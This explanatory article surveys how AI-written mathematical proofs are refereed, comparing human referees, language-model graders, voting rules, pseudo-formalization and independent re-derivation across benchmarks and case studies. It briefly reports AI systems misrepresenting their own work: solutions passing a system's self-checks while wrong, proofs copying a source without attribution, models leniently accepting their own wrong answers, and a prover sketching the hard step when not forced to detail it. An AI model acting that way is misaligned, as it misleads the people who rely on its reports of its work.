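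A slightly misstated version of a real theorem is harder to catch. Problem 5 asked whether a certain random process can have more than one *invariant measure*, a probability distribution that stays the same as the process runs. ChatGPT's solution used a result that holds for almost every starting point as if it held for all of them. "Almost every" allows exceptions with total probability zero under one invariant measure, but a second invariant measure could be concentrated on those exceptions.

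An ant that always stays in whichever of two rooms it starts in shows why. If one invariant measure puts the ant in the first room, a fact about almost every starting point under that measure need not hold for starting points in the second room. The question was whether a second invariant measure exists, and the cited result could not rule one out. According to the editors, a non-expert would have struggled to pinpoint this error.

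A correct proof can still fail to credit its sources. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a recent proof by the mathematician Richard Schwartz. Two of them did not cite Schwartz's paper, and the third cited it only as background. ProofCouncil's solution followed Schwartz's proof line by line in places and kept its labels. The referees passed all three solutions for correctness, but the editors wrote that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's immediately for lack of attribution.

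### Try lemmas on small cases

A referee can often refute a false lemma without understanding the proof around it, as Problem 3 shows. In that problem, non-negative weights add up to 1, and each weight is included in a total independently with probability p. The task is to find every p for which the total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are.

Suppose someone claimed to prove that this holds for every p up to 1/2. With three weights of 1/3 and p = 0.4, the total must include at least two weights to reach 0.4. The probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so the claim is false. The same three weights give a counterexample for every p strictly between 1/3 and 1/2.

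The UCLA system's solution to this problem relied on a false lemma, and the referees found an explicit counterexample to it. ChatGPT's solution relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources it cited. Even a slightly weaker version of one of them would imply a form of an open conjecture.

ProofCouncil passed Problem 3 without settling every value of p. It found counterexamples for every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1, and proved the inequality for p = 1/k for every positive integer k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The human authors' proof was also partial. It covered every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they thought extending it to 1/3 might be as hard as proving a well-known open conjecture.

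Changing the scale is a quick test for inequalities in geometry. One referee noticed that multiplying every length in Momus's solution to Problem 4 by c multiplies the left sides of two key inequalities by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every scale. The theorem in the problem passes this test because the two sides of each of its inequalities grow by the same factor.

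### Then read line by line

Only a complete reading can catch a wrong sign, a division by something that might be zero, or a constant that depends on a variable it should not. The referee must also check that each term keeps the same meaning throughout. The UCLA system's solution to Problem 7 used the word "admissible" many times without defining it. The referees guessed its meaning from the problem statement, and the proof was correct under that interpretation.

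Correct proofs can take a long time to read. A referee who thought the UCLA system's solution to Problem 6 essentially flawless still found it difficult to check line by line, because its technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated.

### Proofs that answer a different question

Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia writes proofs in prose, checks them and revises them. The company ran it on 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's Erdős website. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, it returned possible solutions to 212 of them, and mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200:

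| Verdict | Solutions | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The other 12 were ambiguous. More than two-thirds of the graded solutions were wrong even though they had passed Aletheia's own checks. Of the 63 that were technically correct, only 13 (about 21%) answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

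*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, also gives the figure of 13. It describes five as seemingly new solutions and the other eight as existing solutions that Aletheia found in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four new solutions, perhaps because an older solution came to light later, a common problem with Erdős's questions. The same notes report that problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro had proved, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. A referee therefore has to search the literature as well as check the proof.

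Formal proofs could have removed many of the 137 incorrect solutions before anyone read them. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, a Lean forum discussion started by Asher (2026), the mathematician Kevin Barreto recalls pushing for autoformalisation. The team decided against it because checking the formal statements would have taken too much effort. The team's paper, quoted in the thread, also gives the reason that Lean contained too little of the research literature. Joseph Myers replied that formalisation could still have separated the flawed solutions from the technically correct ones, though it would have helped less in deciding whether the result was interesting.

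### One sign error in three papers

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than a day after publishing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company blamed a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that the other two used.

A wrong sign can do this much damage because it can change which cases are possible. For instance, a² + b² is zero only when a and b are both zero, but a² − b² is zero whenever a and b are equal. If a proof has the first expression where the second is correct, any argument that relies on the incorrect one fails.

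OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news article. The changes included repairs to proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. The revisions and withdrawals together affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release. This figure doesn't estimate how many manuscripts contain errors, since hardly anyone could have read most of them by then. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI welcomed scrutiny and would withdraw papers it could not fix.

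When papers depend on one another, it makes sense to referee the shared results first. Here, one careful reading of the faulty argument would have saved anyone from reading the other two papers in detail.

### When the referee makes the mistake

In August 2026, OpenAI had released ten earlier proofs, all with Lean code. One concerns a game played n times by two players who share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate. It shows that their chance of winning every round falls exponentially as n grows. Sienicki and Sienicki reported in an early audit that a key condition in this proof was the wrong way round, but they later withdrew the objection.

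In the paper, the condition is

(1/(n − |D|)) · Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ,

where the sum runs over all rounds i outside a set D. W_D means that the players win every round in D, and the bar in W̄ᵢ means that they *lose* round i. In words, if the players win all the rounds in D, their average chance of losing each remaining round is above δ.

At least one of the remaining rounds must then have a chance of losing above δ. Adding that round to D multiplies the probability of winning every round in D by less than 1 − δ. If the condition continues to hold with δ = 0.1, 20 such steps reduce this probability to less than 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

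The auditors had worked from text extracted from the PDF, and the extraction software had dropped the bar. The condition therefore seemed to require that the players' average chance of *winning* each remaining round be above δ. That would not help the proof, because players who always win satisfy it and their chance of winning every round never falls. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, but that formula was not in OpenAI's paper.

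Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, has since given a different proof that the chance falls exponentially, with a better rate than OpenAI's. Referees can easily avoid the audit's mistake by checking the typeset page before reporting an error, especially if the objection depends on a sign, a bar or an index.

Sienicki and Sienicki then examined 18 reports on the ten proofs and found no confirmed error in any main result. But the reports vary a lot in depth, and three of the proofs have only one report each. Two referees disagreed about the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which limits the size of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. One asked for minor revisions, while the other asked for major revisions because several steps are too compressed to check.

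Sienicki and Sienicki classify this proof as "verification incomplete", which is more informative than saying that nobody has found an error. The doubt mainly concerns the prose proof, since OpenAI also has a Lean proof of the theorem. Sienicki and Sienicki's review isn't fully independent, because they helped to organise and write the reports it assesses.

### What refereeing costs

ChatGPT's answers in the second First Proof batch cost about $12 each to produce. If all 30 referees worked for both days, checking the 39 solutions took 60 working days in total, or about a day and a half per solution. At that rate, checking OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take one full-time reader about 1,100 working days, or nearly five years. It would probably take much longer, because some are almost 200 pages long and referees have no human solutions to compare them with.

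Wrong proofs take up much of the time experts spend refereeing. In the Aletheia study, mathematicians had to judge about 15 solutions for each one that answered the intended question. Even a promising proof can need a lot of work. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 10.

First Proof paid its referees. Lauren Williams, one of its organisers, calls grading AI-written solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. According to the article, normal peer review of a mathematical proof takes half a year or more.

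Experts can't referee everything that AI systems now produce, and some may not want to. The day after OpenAI's October release, a group of professional mathematicians said in a statement that nobody in the field had asked for this work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with the company. 金融界 reports that Terence Tao shared the statement.

Whoever submits an AI-written proof can make it easier to check by identifying the hardest step, giving an exact theorem number for every citation, and listing the other unpublished results that the proof uses. A referee could then check the most doubtful parts first, and return the paper if a cited theorem is not at the location given.

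## Grading prose proofs with language models

Experts took about a day and a half to referee a solution in the second First Proof batch. A language model can grade a short proof in minutes. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid about $0.0016 per proof to grade answers to olympiad problems with GPT-OSS-120B, a model anyone can download, and $0.16 per proof with Claude Opus 4.7. Research papers are longer and cost more to grade, but a model could still read every page of a release like OpenAI's.

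Language-model graders make many mistakes. In the Aletheia study, for example, 137 wrong solutions passed the system's own checks. A grader's error rate depends heavily on its setup. The simplest setup is a single prompt that contains the problem and the proof and asks for a list of errors and a verdict. The user can also supply a known correct solution, make the model examine one step at a time, or run it several times and combine the verdicts.

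### With or without a reference solution

Olympiad organisers write a *reference solution* to each problem and a *marking scheme*, which lists how many of the seven points each part of an answer earns. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much these help a grader. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as a lemma applied without justification. They chose each error to lower the grade by a certain number of points. The resulting test set, Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions graded by human experts.

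The main measure of agreement is 1 when two graders always give the same grade and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. Two human experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and the marking scheme. Without either, the best model reached 0.53.

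Several models were also too generous. Kimi K2.5, for instance, awarded on average about two points out of seven too many. Ospanov and colleagues improved the grades by having a model argue for each grade from 0 to 7 and then judge repeatedly which argument was fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63, but the method needs a reference solution.

Nobody has a reference solution for a new theorem, so tests that provide one are likely to overstate how well models would grade proofs in research. Grayzel's graders all had a reference solution, and Grayzel makes no claim about how they would do without one. An earlier study that Grayzel cites found that cheap models were about 10% less accurate than the strongest ones when neither had a reference. With a reference, this gap disappeared, presumably because the graders had less to work out themselves.

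### Most graders accept too much

Planted errors are useful because the experimenters know where they are, but they may differ from the errors AI systems make by themselves. The benchmark *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses natural errors, found in 200 solutions by three AI models to 80 recent competition problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake, and 780 steps were wrong by this standard.

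Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders. The weaker ones failed by accepting nearly every step. Judging from its scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held for every input but proved it for only one. Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open models of its size, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

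Stronger models still have this problem on advanced mathematics. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested graders on AI-written proofs and also compared their explanations with those of experts:

| Grader | Correct proofs rejected | Wrong proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted, or rejected without a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21% | 27% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 61% |
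| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 62% | 65% |

In the first worked example, a pass from the checker multiplied the odds that a proof was correct by 18. A pass from GPT-5.5 multiplies them by only about 3 (79/27), and a pass from Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.6 (96/62). If 10% of submitted proofs are correct, a proof that GPT-5.5 accepts has about a 25% chance of being correct. Newer models may do better, but these were among the strongest available in the summer of 2026.

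The last column matters to anyone who wants to use the grader's explanation. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the wrong proofs, but its explanation matched the experts' for only 55%. When it rejected a wrong proof for a different reason, an author who fixed the problem it described could still be left with the real error.

### Whole proof or one step at a time

A grader that reads a whole proof at once can pass over a hard step. Pandit and colleagues compared two prompts for finding the first error in a solution. One asked for it directly, and the other asked for a verdict on every step, from which they read off the first error. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. Asking for a verdict on every step raised this score from 71% to 77% for GPT-5 and from 52% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weaker models improved less consistently, and some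 got worse at balancing errors on correct solutions against errors on flawed ones.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches. Its grader reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as it finds an error. This takes at most seven readings (1 + 2 + 4), and usually fewer when an error is obvious, because the grader tends to find it in the first reading. In a test on 1,000 olympiad answers, GPT-5-mini rejected about 66% of the flawed answers when it read each answer once. With the divided readings, it rejected 82%, but the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

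Close reading also helped on research mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an AI agent that checks each step and has to confirm a suspected flaw before reporting it. The agent found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs in the test and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones. Ten proofs are too few to show that its false acceptance rate is close to zero, since a grader that misses a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

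One of the three valid proofs the agent rejected shows how hard it can be to classify a false rejection. The proof divided by the diagonal entries of a *positive semidefinite* matrix. Such a matrix can have a zero on its diagonal (for example, the 2 × 2 matrix with 0 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and then the division fails. The human expert had assumed that the diagonal entries were positive, as they usually are in that field. The agent was right that the proof as written had a gap, but one extra sentence would have fixed it.

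### Combining several verdicts

A language model can give different verdicts on the same proof, so people often run it several times or use several models, then combine the verdicts. A *majority rule* accepts the proof if more than half of the verdicts are favourable, and a *unanimous rule* accepts it only if all of them are.

Grayzel compared the two rules on IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 answers to olympiad problems, graded by human experts. Three cheap models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, graded every answer using a reference solution. Grayzel counted an answer as correct if its human grade was at least six out of seven points, and 341 answers met that threshold.

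Grayzel reports the results as *precision* and *recall*, with "correct" as the positive class. Precision is then the share of accepted proofs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct proofs that the grader accepts. Other researchers use "contains an error" as the positive class. For them, precision is the share of rejected proofs that really contain an error, and recall is the share of flawed proofs that the grader rejects. Here are Grayzel's results with both conventions (the last two rows follow from the counts):

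| | Majority rule | Unanimous rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs accepted | 311 | 265 |
| Correct proofs rejected | 30 | 76 |
| Wrong proofs accepted | 107 | 45 |
| Wrong proofs rejected | 552 | 614 |
| Precision, "correct" positive | 0.744 | 0.855 |
| Recall, "correct" positive | 0.912 | 0.777 |
| Precision, "contains an error" positive | 0.948 | 0.890 |
| Recall, "contains an error" positive | 0.838 | 0.932 |

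Requiring unanimity raises precision and lowers recall under the first convention, and does the reverse under the second. A reader who compares two graders' precision without checking which class counts as positive can choose the wrong grader.

In either convention, requiring a unanimous vote to accept a proof, rather than a majority, cuts false acceptances from 107 to 45 but adds 46 false rejections. Unanimity is the better rule when accepting a wrong proof would do a lot of harm, for example when the verdicts serve as a training reward. The majority rule is better for deciding which proofs an expert should look at, because it rejects fewer correct ones.

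The precision of 0.855 depends on the share of correct answers in this collection, which was 34%. The unanimous rule accepted 45 of the 659 wrong answers, or 6.8%. If only 10% of the answers were correct and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 0.56. However, many of the wrongly accepted answers were borderline. Humans had given 32 of these 45 answers 4 or 5 points, but Grayzel's models could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round an almost complete proof up or down.

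The best single model varied by test. GPT-OSS-120B led on a sample of 200 answers and DeepSeek led on all 1,000. Gemma, the weakest on IMO-GradingBench, led on a separate benchmark of 435 proofs. The effect of the combining rule was more stable. On the separate benchmark, the unanimous rule again had higher precision for correct proofs (0.887 against 0.786) and lower recall (0.585 against 0.819).

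Grayzel's majority vote combined different models. A majority vote over several runs of the *same* model does little to find errors. Suppose each run independently has a 30% chance of noticing a certain error. The chance that at least two out of three runs notice it is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%, so the majority vote is less likely to catch the error than a single run. If one objection is enough to reject the proof, the chance of catching the error rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In experiments, Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over up to 16 short runs of one model and found almost no improvement, whereas letting the model reason for longer before answering helped a lot. Huang and colleagues also saw almost no change from majority votes but steady gains from rejecting a proof after any objection.

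### What repeated grading can't find

Repeated runs help more when they miss different errors. Suppose each wrong proof has one error, and a grader misses it 40% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that eight runs all miss it is 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007. Requiring all eight runs to accept a proof would then stop nearly all wrong proofs.

But the same 40% average miss rate can also arise if the model never detects 20% of errors, perhaps because it lacks a definition or makes the same mistake as the proof writer, and misses each of the others 25% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4). In that case, the share of errors missed in all eight runs is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25⁸, or just over 20%, and more runs can't bring it below 20%.

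Repeated runs also produce more false alarms. If each run independently has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, the probability that eight runs all accept it is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

| Runs, all of which must accept | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted, independent misses | Wrong proofs accepted, 20% of errors invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 16% | 25% |
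| 4 | 81% | 2.6% | 20.3% |
| 8 | 66% | 0.07% | 20.0% |

If 10% of submitted proofs are correct and the misses are independent, a proof that passes eight runs has a 99% chance of being correct. With invisible errors, the chance is 27%, down from 31% after four runs, because the last four runs reject many correct proofs and hardly any wrong ones.

Running a grader repeatedly on proofs with known errors shows whether its misses are random or whether it accepts the same invalid proofs each time, which a single error rate can't show. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* reports that three standard grading methods repeatedly accepted the same invalid proofs, and concludes that the misses were not random. Regrading with a different model may therefore help more than running the same one again, especially if that model didn't write the proof, since some models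 are lenient towards their own proofs.

### Pseudo-Formalization

Another approach is to rewrite the proof so that its errors are easier to see. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, borrow the structure of a formal proof but keep ordinary mathematical language. Their method has four stages:

1. A language model splits the proof into *modules*. Each one states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that leads from one to the other, and lists the other modules whose conclusions it uses. No chain of these uses may lead back to where it started, because that would make the proof circular. The model can then compare the new version with the original and correct any differences.
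2. The model checks each module alone. It assumes that the conclusions of the modules it uses are correct, but it has to check that their premises hold before they are applied.
3. In the *calibration* stage, the model reads all the error reports and reaches a verdict according to a standard the user has set. A typing mistake might matter to a journal but not to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.
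4. The whole procedure runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

Barkallah and colleagues illustrate this with a solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. One part of the solution proved that a certain set S of numbers can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The second claim is stronger, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first but not the second. In the original solution, the two claims were far enough apart that a reader could miss the change. In the new version, the earlier conclusion appeared next to the argument that misused it, and the grader rejected the lemma.

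Short modules also suit language models, which tend to do worse as their input gets longer. On Hard2Verify, the amount of text the grader had to read at once did not increase with proof length.

The translation can introduce or remove errors. If the model silently repairs a faulty step while rewriting it, the grader will approve an argument that isn't in the original, much as an AI system can turn a faulty prose proof into valid Lean code. Comparing the two versions reduces this risk, and Barkallah and colleagues got worse results without the comparison. But a language model also makes the comparison, and no proof kernel checks it.

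They compared the method with the same models using an ordinary grading prompt. In all these tests, "contains an error" is the positive class, and recall is the share of known errors the grader found.

With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps on Hard2Verify, but Pseudo-Formalization flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. It also caught more of the flawed proofs, though its precision in judging whole proofs was not always higher.

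The second test used 100 mathematics papers from the preprint server arXiv whose authors had later announced corrections, which gave 109 errors with known locations. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of these errors after eight runs. Pseudo-Formalization found more of them than the ordinary prompt and raised fewer objections that matched no known error, but it still raised several such objections per paper. Some of these may have been real errors that the authors hadn't noticed or mentioned, so the measured precision is a lower limit.

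The third test used AI-written solutions from the second First Proof batch, with the referees' reports as the answer key. Barkallah and colleagues left out one of the four AI systems, whose solutions each had many errors, and kept only solutions on which the referees agreed. This left 13 flawed solutions and three correct ones, with 24 errors in total. The grader was now GPT-5.5, which had web access to look up cited results and instructions to search for counterexamples. An error counted as found only if the grader both located and explained it correctly.

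A single run of Pseudo-Formalization found 66% of the errors (about 16 of the 24), with a precision of 0.77. The ordinary prompt found 54% (13 errors), with almost the same precision. More runs raised Pseudo-Formalization's share only to 71%, about one more error, and hardly changed the ordinary prompt's share, as one would expect if the model cannot detect some errors.

An improvement of three or four errors out of 24 is encouraging but small. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched it. The test included only three correct proofs, so it gives little evidence about false rejections. Rejecting a flawed proof is also easier than finding every error in it, because one serious error is enough to reject it.

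### When the human label is wrong

A benchmark counts every disagreement with the human graders as the model's mistake, but the humans make mistakes too. Huang and colleagues looked at answers from IMO-GradingBench that the human graders had marked correct and the models had rejected, and sorted the models' objections by hand:

| Grader | Serious error the humans had missed | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
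|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, about half or more of the supposed false alarms identified serious errors in the proofs, so their actual false rejection rates are lower than the benchmark's figures. The small Qwen model really was raising false alarms.

Grayzel's results are less favourable to the models. GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of the disputed answers without seeing the human grade or the cheap models' scores. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the cheap models on 18. Many of these cases depended on a single judgement, such as whether an olympiad answer may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Human experts disagree about such things too. In Nader, Aljabea and colleagues' *GTBench* (2026), which includes graduate-level proofs about networks, chance-corrected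 agreement between pairs of human graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. A user can avoid some of these disputes by telling the grader what the proof may assume without proof.

A grader's objection is easier to use than its acceptance, whatever the grader's error rate. An objection points to a particular step, and an expert can often tell quickly whether that step is wrong. To confirm an acceptance, the expert has to check the whole proof.

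### Errors in a 940-page human proof

Graders can also find errors in human work, as a case from November 2026 shows. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript by the mathematician Alessandro Masullo. The manuscript, written without AI, proposed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), a Chinese news article from 大皖新闻, reports that Masullo had started the work 12 years earlier and that the proof was meant to cover a somewhat wider range of functions than Alpöge's.

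About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof that they had found with the help of different AI models. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the manuscript for months.

The speed is impressive, but the manuscript was an easy test. It appeared a year earlier than planned, and 大皖新闻 reports that Masullo and Conrad already knew it had scattered gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that Masullo described it as far from ready. The models may therefore have found problems that Masullo already knew about. Finding nothing in eight hours would have been only weak evidence that the proof was correct, because eight runs of either method in the arXiv test missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

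## Deriving the result again and trying to refute it

A grader that follows a proof line by line can be led to accept a mistake. One way to avoid this is to set the proof aside and derive the theorem again. Another is to assume that the proof is wrong and look for the error.

### Proving the theorem again

In independent re-derivation, a second solver (a person or an AI system) sees the statement but not the first proof. Asking this solver whether the statement is true is better than asking for a proof, because a request for a proof reveals the first solver's answer.

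If the second solver returns a disproof, at least one of the two arguments is wrong. If it returns nothing, the checker learns little, since the theorem may simply be hard. If it returns a proof, someone has to check that proof too, so the method takes a lot of work and makes most sense for results that other papers depend on.

A second derivation that agrees with the first is evidence for the theorem but not for the first proof, which may reach a true conclusion through a false step. For example, Jain's proof about games with entangled players is good evidence for the theorem OpenAI had announced, but it can't show that every line of OpenAI's argument is correct.

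A checker who wants to test more of the first proof can give the second solver the theorem and a list of the lemmas, without their proofs. The solver then tries to prove each lemma and to deduce the theorem from them. If it proves all but one, the checker can start by examining the first solver's proof of that lemma. The list also passes on some of the first solver's choices, so a badly chosen definition will affect both derivations.

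### When two solvers make the same mistake

Two derivations are worth more than one only if they tend to fail on different problems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

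p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, the share that both accept is 0.5% when their errors are independent (ρ = 0). The share rises to about 2.5% when ρ = 0.3, and to 5% if the first model makes every error the second makes.

Running the same model again is the weakest form of re-derivation, for the same reason that rerunning one grader helps little. A different model may also make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies.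 Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also found confident errors that recurred across companies more often than chance would explain.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing across families cut the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the models' individual error rates explained the rest. A more accurate second solver may therefore help more than one that just comes from a different family.

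Two proofs can share an error even when different developers trained the models that wrote them. For example, both proofs may cite the same incorrect published lemma. A checker can list the outside results each proof uses and separately check those that appear in both. If the second solver is asked to use a different technique, such as a direct calculation instead of an argument by contradiction, the proofs will probably share fewer results.

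Some errors shared by two models can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and these contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were. The same check for a theorem is to ask for a proof of it in one session and a proof of its negation in another. A solver that consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one will still pass.

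### Why a model should not check its own proof

The problem of shared errors gets worse when the second model reads the first one's argument. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, tested six models on wrong answers only, so every acceptance was a mistake. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after adjusting for how often each model accepts answers and how convincing its errors are.

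*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across 37 models and nine sets of problems. Filtering solutions through a checker improved accuracy most when the checker came from a different model family, and hardly at all when a model checked itself. Accuracy improved more on mathematical and logical problems than on most others. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept a wrong solution from themselves or a closely related model.

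A difference in tasks may explain why this looks at odds with the small benefit that Gorbett and colleagues measured. Their models judged short claims that neither model had written, whereas Lu and colleagues' checkers read full solutions. If much of the bias comes from reading an argument in a familiar style, changing the model family should matter more for grading a proof than for deriving the theorem from its statement alone.

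*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that writes and checks proofs of research problems, and reports two versions of this bias. When one session both wrote and checked a proof, the model could still see its own reasoning and tended to accept it. Using separate sessions with the same model fixed this, but the checker still missed subtle flaws because it reasoned in the same way as the prover. In the finished system, the checker sees only the problem and the final proof.

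QED can also use different models as prover and checker, but in the successful runs that An and colleagues describe, the same model did both jobs on any given problem. Their results therefore test separate contexts for the prover and checker, not different model families.

QED's results with GPT-5.5 as checker are good. It accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. An and colleagues call this a false positive rate of zero, but the figure is the share of accepted proofs that were wrong. Seventeen proofs are too few to show that this share is close to zero, and several of them probably answer the same questions, since QED solved only five of its 18 research projects.

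A checker from another model family raises false alarms of its own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used a keyword search to attribute 187 of 1,995 false alarms (9.4%) to the reviewing model's own assumptions. Most of these were claims that some feature or tool did not exist. The equivalent in mathematics would be a model rejecting a recent theorem because it had never encountered the result. Looking at the cited paper can settle such a case.

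### Attacking the proof

A sensible order of attack on a proof is:

1. Search for a counterexample to each lemma, starting with the smallest cases.
2. Try extreme cases, such as zero, one, the empty set, equal values and very large values.
3. Evaluate both sides of each equation or inequality numerically.
4. Remove a hypothesis and see whether the proof still seems to work.
5. Ask which step a hostile critic would reject, and demand that step in full.

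Here is a short proof to try to refute. The theorem is that if a whole number n greater than 1 is not a perfect square, then √n is irrational, meaning that it cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers.

> Suppose √n = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = nb², so n divides a².
>
> **Lemma.** If n divides a², then n divides a.
>
> So a = nc for some whole number c. Substituting gives b² = nc², so n divides b², and by the lemma n divides b. Then a and b have the common factor n, which contradicts the assumption that a/b was in lowest terms.

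The theorem is true, and for n = 2 this is the standard proof. A few lines of Python test the lemma:

```
from math import isqrt

for n in range(2, 50):
    if isqrt(n) ** 2 == n:
        continue                      # skip perfect squares
    for a in range(1, 50):
        if a * a % n == 0 and a % n != 0:
            print(n, a)
```

The first line of output is `8 4`. The number 8 divides 4² = 16 but does not divide 4, so the lemma is false. It holds for 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, so a check that stopped at 7 would have missed the error.

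Removing a hypothesis exposes the same problem without any calculation. The proof never uses the assumption that n is not a perfect square, so it would also "prove" that √4 is irrational. Since √4 is 2, some step must be wrong, although this check doesn't show which one.

The lemma holds when no square greater than 1 divides n, and this is enough to repair the proof. Any n can be written as m²k, where no square greater than 1 divides k. Then √n = m√k, and k is greater than 1 because n is not a perfect square, which is the hypothesis missing from the original proof. The original argument shows that √k is irrational, so √n is too. Deriving the result independently would not have found the error, because a second solver would have proved the theorem correctly and agreed with the first.

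A search that finds no counterexample is usually weak evidence. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39 and fails at 40, where it equals 41². But some numerical tests have a known error rate. Two different polynomials in one variable of degree at most 20 can agree at no more than 20 points. Suppose a proof claims that two such polynomials are identical. If the checker compares their exact values at a whole number chosen at random from the first million, a false claim has at most a 20 in 1,000,000 chance of passing.

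Requiring the hardest step to be written out in full helps because AI systems often leave it vague. QED's prover has to mark each difficult original step and explain it in detail, and the checker looks for difficult steps that the prover left unmarked. When An and colleagues removed this rule on two probability problems that each needed a lower and an upper bound, the prover worked out the easier lower bound and only sketched the upper one.

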